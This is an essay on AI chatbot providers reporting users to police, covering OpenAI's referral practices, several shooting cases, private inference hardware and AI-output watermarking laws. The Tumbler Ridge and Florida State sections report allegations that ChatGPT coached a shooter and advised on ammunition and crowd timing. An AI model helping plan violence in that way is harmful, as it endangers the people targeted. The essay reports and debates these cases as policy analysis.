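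OpenAI made 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. The number of offenders may be lower, because OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or image. Hash matching makes known abuse images relatively easy to recognise, but it can't identify a plan to shoot somebody, and a person planning a murder may use the same words as a novelist writing about one.

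### How OpenAI decides whom to report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides whether to notify police. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag possible problems in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context and review any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for a deeper investigation, which uses "structured criteria" to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time.

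Most account bans are not reported to the police. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026), citing a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who had asked about making biological weapons and poisons, without telling the authorities. Some of those users were presumably curious or writing fiction. Still, a reporting threshold based on imminent violence is poorly suited to a weapon that might take a year to make.

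OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. If it still had about 800 million users, as in October 2025, that is roughly one referral for every four million users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has also not published the structured criteria or the error rates of its classifiers and reviewers. It promises a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including any of these figures.

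The reviewers may also have too much to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it receives.

Some referrals seem to have been justified. In March 2026 a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in a sports centre car park. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to local police. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). He had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan, but few people would want OpenAI not to have reported him.

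### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Five were pupils at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

OpenAI described its handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). An automated system detected the shooter's account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI found that the shooter had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave that account to the police.

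O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referring accounts to police and would refer the first account if it were found today. Global News asked when the criteria had changed but got no answer. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use. Canada's AI minister said OpenAI would re-examine old flagged cases under the new standard, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

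It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A warning from OpenAI might have prompted them to look into the shooter again, or they might have filed it without acting.

The dispute later widened to include what ChatGPT had said to the shooter. In September the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it described as the shooter's conversations with the chatbot, without disclosing its sources, and drew attention to ChatGPT's possible role in coaching the attack, according to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026). If the transcripts are genuine, OpenAI should have done more than report the user.

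### Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. OpenAI says that after learning of the shooting, it identified an account it believed belonged to the suspect and gave the information to police. OpenAI seems to have failed to notice the danger in this case, whereas in the Tumbler Ridge case people at the company had looked at the account and decided against a referral.

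A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He alleged that ChatGPT had advised the gunman on guns, ammunition, and when and where he would find the most people on campus. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged violence.

Both accounts could be true. A student might ask when the student union is busiest to avoid the lunch queue, but the same question is alarming next to one about ammunition. In the policy it published that same month, OpenAI said that some risks become clear only from a pattern within or across conversations, and that it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise them. In October it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and would be able to end chats with users who seemed fixated on violence. OpenAI might pause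 their accounts after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

To recognise such patterns, a company has to connect more of what each user says over time, which makes the monitoring more intrusive for everyone.

### Strasbourg

RAID, a French police unit that handles sieges and terrorist attacks, arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg on 3 April 2026. He had told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill an agent of the CIA, Mossad or the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence agency. He said he had been testing the system.

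According to Ground News' *37-year-old man attacks intelligence agents via ChatGPT*, OpenAI reported the messages to the FBI, which alerted the French authorities through Pharos, France's portal for reporting illegal online content. Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg* instead credits the FBI with detecting the exchange. The first version seems more likely, because OpenAI could see the chat and has a procedure for reporting such chats.

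Police searched the man's home and found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing beyond typing to an AI. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and after his release from custody he was committed to a hospital against his will.

One could defend the referral, since people expect a company to report an explicit threat to kill. But a few typed sentences led to an armed raid on a man who seems to have needed a doctor. Critics had predicted this when OpenAI first disclosed its policy in 2025. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* records their objections that the policy would send armed police to mental health crises and make it easier to "swat" people, which means tricking police into raiding their homes. A malicious person could do this by typing threats into someone else's account.

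### Why most flagged users would be innocent

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if very few users are dangerous. Suppose that 1 in 1,000,000 users is planning violence, and that a classifier catches every one of them while wrongly flagging 1 in 10,000 of the rest. Among 800 million users:

- 800 are planning violence, and the classifier flags all of them.
- About 80,000 are innocent, and the classifier flags them anyway.

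So the classifier flags about 100 innocent users for each real case, and a flagged user has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it missed half of the real cases, it would flag about 200 innocent users for each one it caught.

Human review can greatly improve these odds. If reviewers cleared 99% of the innocent users and referred 90% of the dangerous ones, the police would receive referrals for about 800 innocent people and 720 dangerous ones. That might be acceptable if a referral meant a polite visit from a local officer, but much less so if it meant a RAID team.

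All of these rates are invented, and they probably overstate the reviewers' accuracy, because people who read a chat often can't tell whether its author is serious. OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, which suggests that it reports far fewer people than this example would. That protects innocent users, but probably also means that OpenAI misses some dangerous ones.

### What carries over from the case against client-side scanning

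In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Fourteen security researchers, including several veterans of the key escrow dispute, criticized this kind of client-side scanning in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

Some of their objections depend on the scanner being on the user's phone. A scanner there adds software that hackers can attack, and it has access to a device that holds much of a person's private life. Anyone with a phone can also take the scanner apart and test altered images against it until one goes undetected or a harmless picture triggers a match. These objections mostly don't apply when OpenAI scans chats on its own servers. The user has already sent it the text, and an attacker can test the classifier only by sending messages that might get the account banned.

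The objection about expanding scope also applies to AI companies, and may be stronger. The researchers warned that a system built to find child abuse images could be used to find political material if somebody changed the list of targets. On a phone, outside experts have some chance of noticing such a change. A company can retrain a classifier on its own servers overnight without users being able to tell. If a government ordered the change in secret, nobody outside would know whether the filter was flagging conversations about bombs or about plans to attend a protest.

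The researchers also objected that scanning searches everyone, including people not suspected of anything, makes mistakes, and misses criminals who take precautions. These objections also apply to scanning chatbot conversations. Mistakes are probably more common there, because judging a person's intentions is harder than matching a photograph. Someone who expects OpenAI to read his messages can run a downloaded model on his own computer instead.

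This is a good reason to be wary of letting governments choose what the scanners look for, but it doesn't show that providers should stop scanning. Providers need to detect abuse of their own products, and their scanning intrudes less on privacy than scanning on a phone would.

### Canada's proposals

After Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for federal rules on when AI companies must contact police. The Logic reported that he called OpenAI's promised changes "cold comfort". Federal ministers threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change its practices quickly.

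Bill C-22 does not require AI companies to report dangerous conversations to the police. The government put its chatbot rules in Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act*, which it introduced on 10 June 2026. The bill would require AI chatbot services to reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. They would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. The company would apparently still make the final decision about whether to contact them.

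British Columbia said the bill fell short of what it wanted. In September, after the *Mother Jones* report, its attorney general asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

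### Should reporting be compulsory?

The best argument for a legal duty is that somebody has to set the threshold for reporting, and at present the company does. OpenAI admits that it would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account to the police under its newer criteria. It changed the criteria without public debate and could change them back the same way. A law would also bind companies that take less care than OpenAI.

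*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues for openness about companies' practices instead of compulsory reports. Compulsion could easily produce too many reports. If a company faces a fine for not reporting a dangerous user but no penalty for reporting a harmless one, its lawyers will tell it to report both. Police would then have to find a case like Tumbler Ridge among thousands of reports about harmless users, such as angry teenagers and crime novelists. People with violent thoughts might also stop discussing them with a chatbot that could have encouraged them to get help.

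A duty that applies only to what a company already knows also gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous conversations. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring companies to monitor all users, but that would be mass surveillance, and in the United States it might make the evidence harder to use in court.

Requiring companies to publish their thresholds, referral counts and known mistakes seems clearly worthwhile. The case for requiring them to report conversations to the police is weaker, except perhaps where a trained reviewer has already concluded that somebody's life is in danger. A duty limited to those cases would change little at OpenAI, which says it already reports them, but it would set a minimum for its competitors.

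The EU already has a similar rule. Under Article 18 of its *Digital Services Act*, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. It defines hosting as storing information provided by users at their request, which arguably describes saved chats and uploaded files. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, so it evidently accepts that the Act covers at least some of its services. It is still uncertain whether Article 18 applies to a private conversation with ChatGPT.

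## What happens when the provider cannot read the conversation?

A company can report a frightening chat to the police or hand it over under a warrant only if the company can read it. Some companies now offer private inference, in which the provider runs a model without being able to read the prompts or replies. The model still runs on a server because the most capable models are too big for a phone.

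### How private inference works

A model needs readable text, so the server has to decrypt the user's question. In private inference, it does this inside protected hardware, which keeps its working memory encrypted so that nothing else on the machine can read it. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the AMD processors that Google uses for part of its system. Even the server's operating system can't decrypt their protected memory, so Google should not be able to see what users ask.

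A phone in Leeds can't inspect a server in Oregon. It relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what software it is running. Designs differ, but if the man who asked about antifreeze used such a service, the steps would be roughly these:

1. When the server starts, its processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
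2. The man's phone asks for the signed fingerprint before sending anything. It checks the signature, then looks for the fingerprint in a public software log, which lists the versions the provider has released. If the fingerprint is missing, the phone refuses to send the question.
3. The phone encrypts the question so that only the protected hardware can decrypt it. The machines in between pass along scrambled data.
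4. The hardware decrypts the question, runs the model and sends back an encrypted reply.
5. The hardware discards everything. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), Google's system does this as soon as the session ends, so an intruder who broke in later could not recover old conversations.

The log is append-only, so the provider can add entries but can't quietly delete or change old ones. Attestation proves which software is running, but not whether that software discards the conversation. Researchers can check that only if the provider also publishes the software.

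### What users still have to trust

First, users have to trust the chips. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recorded the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from protected hardware made by Intel and AMD. They could then use the keys to forge attestations, which would make a phone accept a server it should have refused.

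The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server. That rules out most hackers, but the company that runs the server already has physical access, and a government might order the company to use it.

Providers can make this harder. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a tamper-evident public record of every Google machine in Apple's system. For any component that could leak users' data, Apple also requires attestation that relies on chips from at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker who broke one manufacturer's chip would still have to break another's.

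Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its system. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days on the review, which excluded the AMD-based platform and the phone apps, both of which users have to trust. NCC Group concluded that Google had tightly limited the risk of exposing users' data, unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose it. A government order could force Google to do so.

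The phone's software checks the attestation, so an altered app could skip the check. The published server software might also contain a flaw that nobody has noticed. The intruders' code was in Juniper's software for about three years before the company disclosed it.

Finally, users have to trust the encryption itself. EUalive's *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026) reports that a coalition of US technology companies made an urgent appeal to organisations in December 2026 over fears about what AI might do to encryption. Someone who records encrypted prompts today might be able to read them later if the encryption is broken.

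### The systems in use

| Service | What people use it for | Protected hardware | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Requests too demanding for an Apple device | Apple's own chips; Intel and Nvidia chips at Google Cloud | All the server software, which Apple publishes; researchers can also test live machines |
| Meta's Incognito Chat | Conversations with Meta AI | AMD and Nvidia chips | Software fingerprints in a log that an outside company keeps |
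| Google's Private AI Compute | Some features of Pixel phones | AMD chips and Google's own AI chips | NCC Group's review and a technical brief |
| Confer | General chatbot | Rented servers with protected processors | Server code and a public log of releases |

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 and later extended it to Google's data centres. Apple promised to publish the software for those machines too, but said the full protections would be phased in during a summer preview. One of Private Cloud Compute's five core requirements is "non-targetability", which means that nobody should be able to target one user's data without attacking the whole system. In Apple's original design, requests don't identify the user's account, and an outside company relays them to hide the user's IP address from Apple's servers.

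Google's system began with narrower uses. The company's *Private AI Compute* gives the examples of summarising recordings and making timely suggestions on the latest Pixel phones. The system therefore obstructs police less than a private version of Google's main chatbot would.

Meta launched its version, Incognito Chat, for private AI conversations on WhatsApp on 13 May 2026, promising that conversations "are not saved" and that messages disappear by default (Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026)). The feature was also due to reach the separate Meta AI app, according to Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations*. ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026) reports that Meta can still see that somebody opened Incognito Chat. A retention mandate could plausibly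 cover that information. In August, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) still listed questions about the feature that needed verification.

Confer shows that a small company can do this too. Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded Signal, launched it in December 2025.

Two months before Meta's launch, the first part of Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* proposed a similar "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health, with no training or advertising, little human review, and technical limits on what the company's own staff could see. He noted that ordinary temporary chats don't offer this, because the provider can usually still read them for a while.

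### Encrypting only the history

Some services encrypt saved chats with a key that only the user holds, but still decrypt each prompt on an ordinary server to answer it. Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, launched in July 2025 with this design. Proton says it keeps no logs of the prompts. If it keeps that promise, a warrant for last month's conversations would produce only encrypted text.

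A warrant could still reach future conversations, because the prompts are briefly readable on Proton's servers. In 2020 a court in Cologne ordered Tutanota, a German email company that encrypts its customers' stored mail, to copy one user's new emails as they arrived, before encrypting them. Tutanota had to write new software to do it. A similar order to a chatbot company would not require it to break any encryption, and its customers would have no attestation to warn them.

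### What a capability mandate could require

The simplest way to comply with a mandate would be to withdraw private inference from the country and send users' questions to the ordinary chatbot. Apple did something like this with encrypted iCloud backups in the UK. Users would notice because an option would disappear from their phones.

Whether a government could directly order a withdrawal depends on the country. The Australian ban covers anything that would make "systemic methods of authentication or encryption less effective", and ending private inference for every Australian seems to do that, though an official might argue that removing a protection isn't the same as building a weakness into it. The UK has no such ban, and Apple's current case may decide whether the government can use a notice to control the security a company offers.

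Alternatively, a government could let the service continue but require a change for everyone. For example, each server might save a copy of every conversation, encrypted to a key that someone held for the police. This would be key escrow again, and a very clear case of a systemic weakness. It would also be hard to hide, because the altered software would have a new fingerprint. Phones would not use the software until the company added it to the log, and researchers could then examine it.

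Police would presumably prefer a change that affected only their suspect. An ordinary chatbot company could quietly connect him to a separate copy of the service that recorded everything. If a private service tried this, his phone would not send his question, because the copy's fingerprint would be missing from the log. In Apple's design, the company would also struggle to pick out his requests from everyone else's.

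The company would have to get around the check somehow, and the legal position depends on how it did so:

- It could add the altered software to the log. Anyone could then see the entry, and every other user's phone would accept the altered software too. A dishonest employee could use it against any of them, so this is probably a systemic weakness even if police intend it for one man.
- It could extract a key from its own hardware and forge the attestation. A stolen key might fool other people's phones as well, so the same objection applies.
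- It could send the suspect's phone an altered app that skipped the check. The government's case is best here, because Australian law expressly allows for an update aimed at one person's device. As with the special iPhone software that the FBI wanted in 2016, much would depend on whether a thief could adapt the altered app to work on other phones.

The log covers server software, so an altered app wouldn't appear in it. But app stores normally give everyone the same version, so Meta would probably need help from Apple or Google to send one person an altered one. Apple controls both its phones' software and its private servers, so it would need less outside help.

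Canada's June text raises a similar question because it excludes risks that relate only to people covered by a warrant. A change confined to one phone might fit that exclusion, but an altered server that every phone would trust should not.

Public logs also make these orders harder to keep secret. A British company is not allowed to reveal that it has received a notice, but if complying means publishing altered software, outsiders might discover the change themselves. They could also miss it, because providers update their software often and a well-disguised flaw could look like an ordinary mistake.

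### What investigators and families lose

The Sherlock Holmes warrant would have been useless against a service that could not read its users' conversations. OpenAI could find that user because it had stored his conversation in a form it could read. If he had used Meta's Incognito Chat, Meta could not have searched for the prompt, and the messages would normally have disappeared from his account too.

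Encrypted messages already pose this problem, but Incognito Chat adds a difficulty because Meta's own product writes half of the conversation, whereas WhatsApp only carries a message from one person to another. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI system when even its maker can't see what people asked it. If a chatbot helped someone plan a murder, the company would have no record of it and no way to notice the pattern and fix the model.

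Families could lose evidence too. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT conversations they had found on his phone. If the messages had disappeared by default, his parents might never have known about them. But a private service could keep the history on the user's phone, where relatives might find it and police could read it with a warrant and the passcode. That seems a better default than deletion for a service that teenagers use.

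Privacy also has benefits that are harder to count. In the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis observes that a conversation the provider can't read is harder to report, compel, demand in a lawsuit or steal, but he accepts that the provider then can't step in to prevent harm. A woman planning to leave a violent husband may need privacy more than intervention, while someone planning a suicide may need intervention more.

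A provider that cannot read conversations is less able to prevent harm, but this loss is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI could read the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats and still did not warn the police. A careful criminal can already run a published model on his own computer, where no provider can see the conversation. Most criminals aren't careful, though, and a private mode inside WhatsApp is much easier to use than a downloaded model.

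### Safeguards inside the protected hardware

A provider that can't read a conversation can still apply safeguards to it. The model's trained refusals work just as well inside protected hardware. A classifier can run there too, and it could block an answer about making a poison, show a crisis line to someone who seemed suicidal, or end the conversation. NCC Group lists "AI Safety Modules" among the parts of Google's system that it reviewed.

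A provider that cannot read conversations would be much worse at spotting the patterns across many requests that Anthropic uses its 30-day logs to detect. If the hardware erases each conversation, someone who tries hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt may look like hundreds of different people. A service could limit this by giving each phone an anonymous token that stops working after several refusals, though a determined attacker might buy more phones.

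The filter could also alert the company, but this would undermine the service's privacy. Most flagged users would be innocent, so staff would have to read their chats to find the dangerous users, and the company could no longer promise that nobody else could read a user's conversations. Once the alerts existed, a government could demand that they cover other subjects.

In one respect, though, a filter in a private service is safer than one on an ordinary server, which the company can change in secret. If the company publishes the private service's filter with its other software, outsiders can see when the filter changes and perhaps what it now looks for. Publishing the filter also lets attackers study it.

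Filters that refuse a request, warn the user or end the chat seem clearly worth having. A filter that alerts someone outside the chat is harder to justify, unless the user sets up the alert himself, for example by asking the service to message his sister if he talks about suicide.

### The EU's roadmap on encryption

The European Commission is working on a Technology Roadmap on encryption, which is supposed to identify ways for police to read encrypted data without weakening cybersecurity. The roadmap is part of the plan for police access to data that the Commission published in June 2025. At that time, the Commission did not say it would propose a law to break encryption, and it expected to finish the roadmap in the second quarter of 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Its Plan to Enable More Effective Law Enforcement Access*.

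The expert group first met in December 2025, and by January the roadmap's expected date had slipped to the fourth quarter of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Access to data for effective law enforcement* (2026). The roadmap does not appear to have come out by early December. A separate project won't give Europol, the EU's police agency, a new decryption platform before 2030.

The European Commission's expert group on encryption has up to 15 members, including representatives of Europol, the EU's cybersecurity agency and its data protection supervisor. *Informal Commission Expert Group for a Technology Roadmap on Encryption* sets out the group's terms of reference, which require any solution to target specific people and data, keep users as secure as before, and allow for oversight. The group must also consider attacks by hostile states. It must list the technical options, test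 each against these requirements, and recommend only those that pass.

EFF expects no method of lawful access to end-to-end encrypted messages to pass, arguing that none preserves security and privacy. It joined more than 80 organisations, companies and experts in a letter urging the Commission to change course. The history of access systems supports the warning. But the group assessing access methods can also consider police hacking of individual devices, which does not alter the encryption, so its work could still be useful.

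The Swedish Delegation's *Non-paper on Lawful Access to Data for Law Enforcement* (April 2026) calls for EU legislation based on "lawful access by design". Companies would have to design their services so that police with a judge's approval could get readable data, and would face penalties for refusing. Sweden also insists that this must not weaken encryption, but it doesn't explain how a company could do both and leaves that to further technical work.

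None of these documents specifically addresses private inference. The terms of reference concentrate on communications and devices, and Sweden's proposal is mainly about messaging. In September 2026, the Joint Research Centre's *How emerging privacy technologies could reshape law enforcement* (2026) announced an assessment with Europol of technologies including encrypted computing, which is closely related to private inference. If a rule requiring data to be readable by design applied to chatbots, it would be very hard to reconcile with a service like Incognito Chat.

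By contrast, EU negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from scanning for child abuse material, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). In late November they were still arguing about how far companies could voluntarily scan other content, and the next talks between the EU institutions were due on 8 December. A company might claim the same exclusion for private inference, but it may not apply, because one end of the conversation is a computer running the company's own software. Lawmakers could protect such services more reliably by naming them in the law.

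### Companies that say they would leave

Several companies have said they would withdraw services from a country rather than weaken their encryption. Signal said this about the UK in 2023, Sweden in 2025 and later Canada. In 2023 Apple said it would remove FaceTime and iMessage from the UK if proposed changes to the *Investigatory Powers Act* forced it to make them less secure.

These threats are hard to judge because few governments have tested them. Parliament passed its changes in 2024, and Apple kept both services in the UK. Signal also stayed, after ministers said they would not use a new scanning power until it was technically feasible. But some companies have carried out such threats. In 2022 India ordered companies that sell VPNs, which hide a user's IP address, to keep customers' names and addresses for five years. ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark removed their servers from the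 country but kept serving Indian customers from abroad. In July 2025 Proton said it was moving most of its equipment, starting with Lumo's, out of Switzerland because of proposed surveillance rules.

Signal could leave a country more easily than Apple or Google, because it is a nonprofit that offers one main product and earns little from any one country. Meta could stay by switching off Incognito Chat in that country and continuing to offer the ordinary version of Meta AI, where it can read conversations.

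So a mandate would more probably lead a company to withdraw the private feature from a country than to leave the country altogether. Police would gain access to the conversations of people who switched to the ordinary chatbot, including some criminals. Everyone else who switched would again have to rely on the company's promises about who could read their chats.

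## Can an AI output be traced to the person who requested it?

Police can sometimes trace an AI output to an account. They can read metadata attached to the file, look for a watermark hidden in the content, or ask an AI company to search its logs for a match. China, India, the EU and California now require AI companies to mark much of what their models produce. None of the four requires the mark to name the user, but a serial number in the mark can lead to the user if the company recorded who received the output.

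### Metadata, watermarks and log searches

Suppose somebody emails a woman a threatening note and an AI-generated picture of her dog lying dead beside a bottle of antifreeze. The police have both but no suspect.

Police might start with the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the image. It could include the names of the company and the model, and an identification number for the picture. If the company signed the metadata digitally, police can check whether anyone has altered it. But a screenshot of the picture doesn't preserve the metadata, and a note pasted into an email never had any. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news media, points out that fact-checkers must currently upload a picture to each AI company's detector in turn to find out whose system made it.

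A watermark is a signal in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes zero-bit watermarks, which show only that AI made something, from multi-bit watermarks, which carry a message such as the model's name. The message can also be a user's number. *CLaW* (2026) proposes that an image service give each registered user a unique message and hide it in every picture that user generates. Anyone with the decoder and the user database could then look up who requested a picture.

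Text is harder to watermark because every word is visible. The usual method is to nudge the model's choice among plausible next words according to a secret pattern. For example, the pattern might favour half the possible tokens at each step, so that ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 100 favoured ones. If the note contains 130, it almost certainly came from the watermarked model, because ordinary text would score that high less than once in 50,000 times. If the sender rewrites half the note in his own words, the count falls to about 115, which ordinary text reaches about one time in 50. A thorough paraphrase would remove the signal.

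Watermarking also needs some freedom in word choice. Watermarks are typically weaker in computer code than in stories, because code leaves the model fewer choices (*From Forensics to Ecosystems*, 2026). Detection may also vary between languages and cultures (*Who Gets Flagged?*, 2026), which would be a serious problem if police relied on it.

Images have more room for a watermark, but *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) notes that a detector may no longer recognise a marked image after somebody edits parts of it. Google puts its SynthID watermark in all the images its AI generates, and *SynthID-Image* (2025), the paper describing the system, acknowledges that attackers can remove or fake many watermarks. Faking is the greater danger if the mark identifies a user, because someone who copied the mark from a neighbour's holiday picture onto the picture of the dead dog would make the neighbour look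 guilty.

A log search works without a mark in the output. The company compares the picture or note with the outputs it has stored, much as OpenAI apparently did with the Sherlock Holmes conversation. An exact search misses a cropped picture or a note with a few words changed, though a looser search may still find it. No search can find an output that the company has erased or never stored, so this method fails with zero data retention, private inference and models that people run on their own computers.

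Even a perfect match leads only to an account, and the person who generated the picture may not be the person who emailed it.

### How many bits, and how many false matches

A watermark needs about 30 bits, each a 0 or a 1, to give each of a billion accounts its own code, because 30 bits allow 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, different codes. With 20 bits there would be about a million codes, so roughly 950 accounts would share each one.

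To identify an account from a 30-bit code, the detector has to read every bit correctly. If it reads each bit correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole code right about 74% of the time (0.99^30). With a billion accounts, about 93% of the possible codes belong to somebody, so most misreadings would point to an innocent person. Longer codes reduce this risk. If the company assigned 60-bit codes at random, a misread code would have about a one in a billion chance of belonging to anyone.

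However, a longer code needs more content, so it is hard to fit in a short note. Many text watermarks encode one bit of the code at each token, so a 30-bit code in a 200-token note would have fewer than seven tokens per bit. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) describes a method that encodes every bit at every token. The detector takes a majority vote on each bit and reports a confidence level for the result. This makes it more practical to embed user numbers in text, but paraphrasing can still corrupt the votes.

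Police could instead test the picture against each account, for example by comparing it with what that account generated. If the test wrongly matched one in a million innocent accounts, running it on a billion accounts would produce about 1,000 false matches. If the real sender's account also matched, an account picked at random from the matches would have about a one in 1,000 chance of being the sender's.

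If police had already used other evidence to narrow the search to 200 accounts, the same test would be expected to produce only 0.0002 false matches, so a match would be strong evidence. A jury told only that the test errs one time in a million could not tell these two cases apart. The test would need to err no more than once in a trillion times to have about a one in 1,000 chance of any false match among a billion accounts.

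False alarms are also a problem for companies that check content for AI labels. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) treats a provably low false alarm rate as the most important requirement for detectors that scan billions of images.

### What the labelling laws require

China's requirements are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and India's are in amendments published in the Gazette of India (2026). In the EU, Article 50 of the *AI Act* contains the duty, and a voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply. The law firm Freshfields summarises the code in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). California's requirements are in the *California AI Transparency Act*.

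| | China | India | EU | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 2 August 2026; 2 December for systems already on the market in August | 2 August 2026 |
| What needs a hidden mark | Files of AI-generated content, including text | Images, audio and video that look or sound real | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
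| Does the mark identify the company or system? | Yes, the company | Yes, the company's system | Not directly, but the company's detector recognises its own mark | Yes, the company, system and version |
| Does it identify the single item? | Yes, by a unique number | Not necessarily | Not required | Apparently, by a unique identifier and the time |
| Does it identify the user? | No | No | No | No |

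China's law comes closest to a tracing system. The accompanying national standard, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, requires a file's metadata to name the company that generated the content and the platform that distributed it, along with the number each assigned to the content. The numbers don't name users, but if the companies kept records matching them to users, police could use the first number to find whoever generated a picture and the second to find whoever posted it.

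Under Chinese rules, a user can ask for a copy of an AI output without a visible label. The company may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep logs for at least six months, apparently including who received the copy. The rules also direct companies to share more labelling information to help fight crime. They encourage watermarks but do not require them.

India's "unique identifier" must identify the company's "computer resource", so a company could arguably put the same identifier on everything it generates. A minister told parliament in August that companies must provide "traceable metadata", IANS reported in *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes* (2026). That suggests the government may expect more than the rule's text requires.

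The EU's marking duty has applied to older systems for only a few days, since 2 December, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026). Under the code, most providers need two kinds of mark, usually signed metadata and a watermark, and text longer than 200 tokens needs a watermark. The first draft would have required fingerprinting or logging where necessary, but the final version makes both optional. This change matters for lawful access because a duty to log every output for later verification would have come close to requiring providers to retain content.

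Under the EU code, providers must let law enforcement, journalists and researchers use their detectors free of charge and without volume limits. If the picture of the dog still contained a watermark, police could use a detector to find out which company to send an order to.

California's law applies to services with more than a million monthly visitors or users (Morgan Lewis, 2026). Companies that run these services must offer the public a detector. It must report any information it finds about the system that made a picture, but withhold personal data about the picture's origin (TechInformed).

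### Could labels identify speakers?

WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, argues in *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) that nothing in India's rules stops the government from making companies map identifiers back to user accounts. The rules also forbid companies to let anyone remove the identifier, so a person whose identifier reveals too much has no lawful way to correct it.

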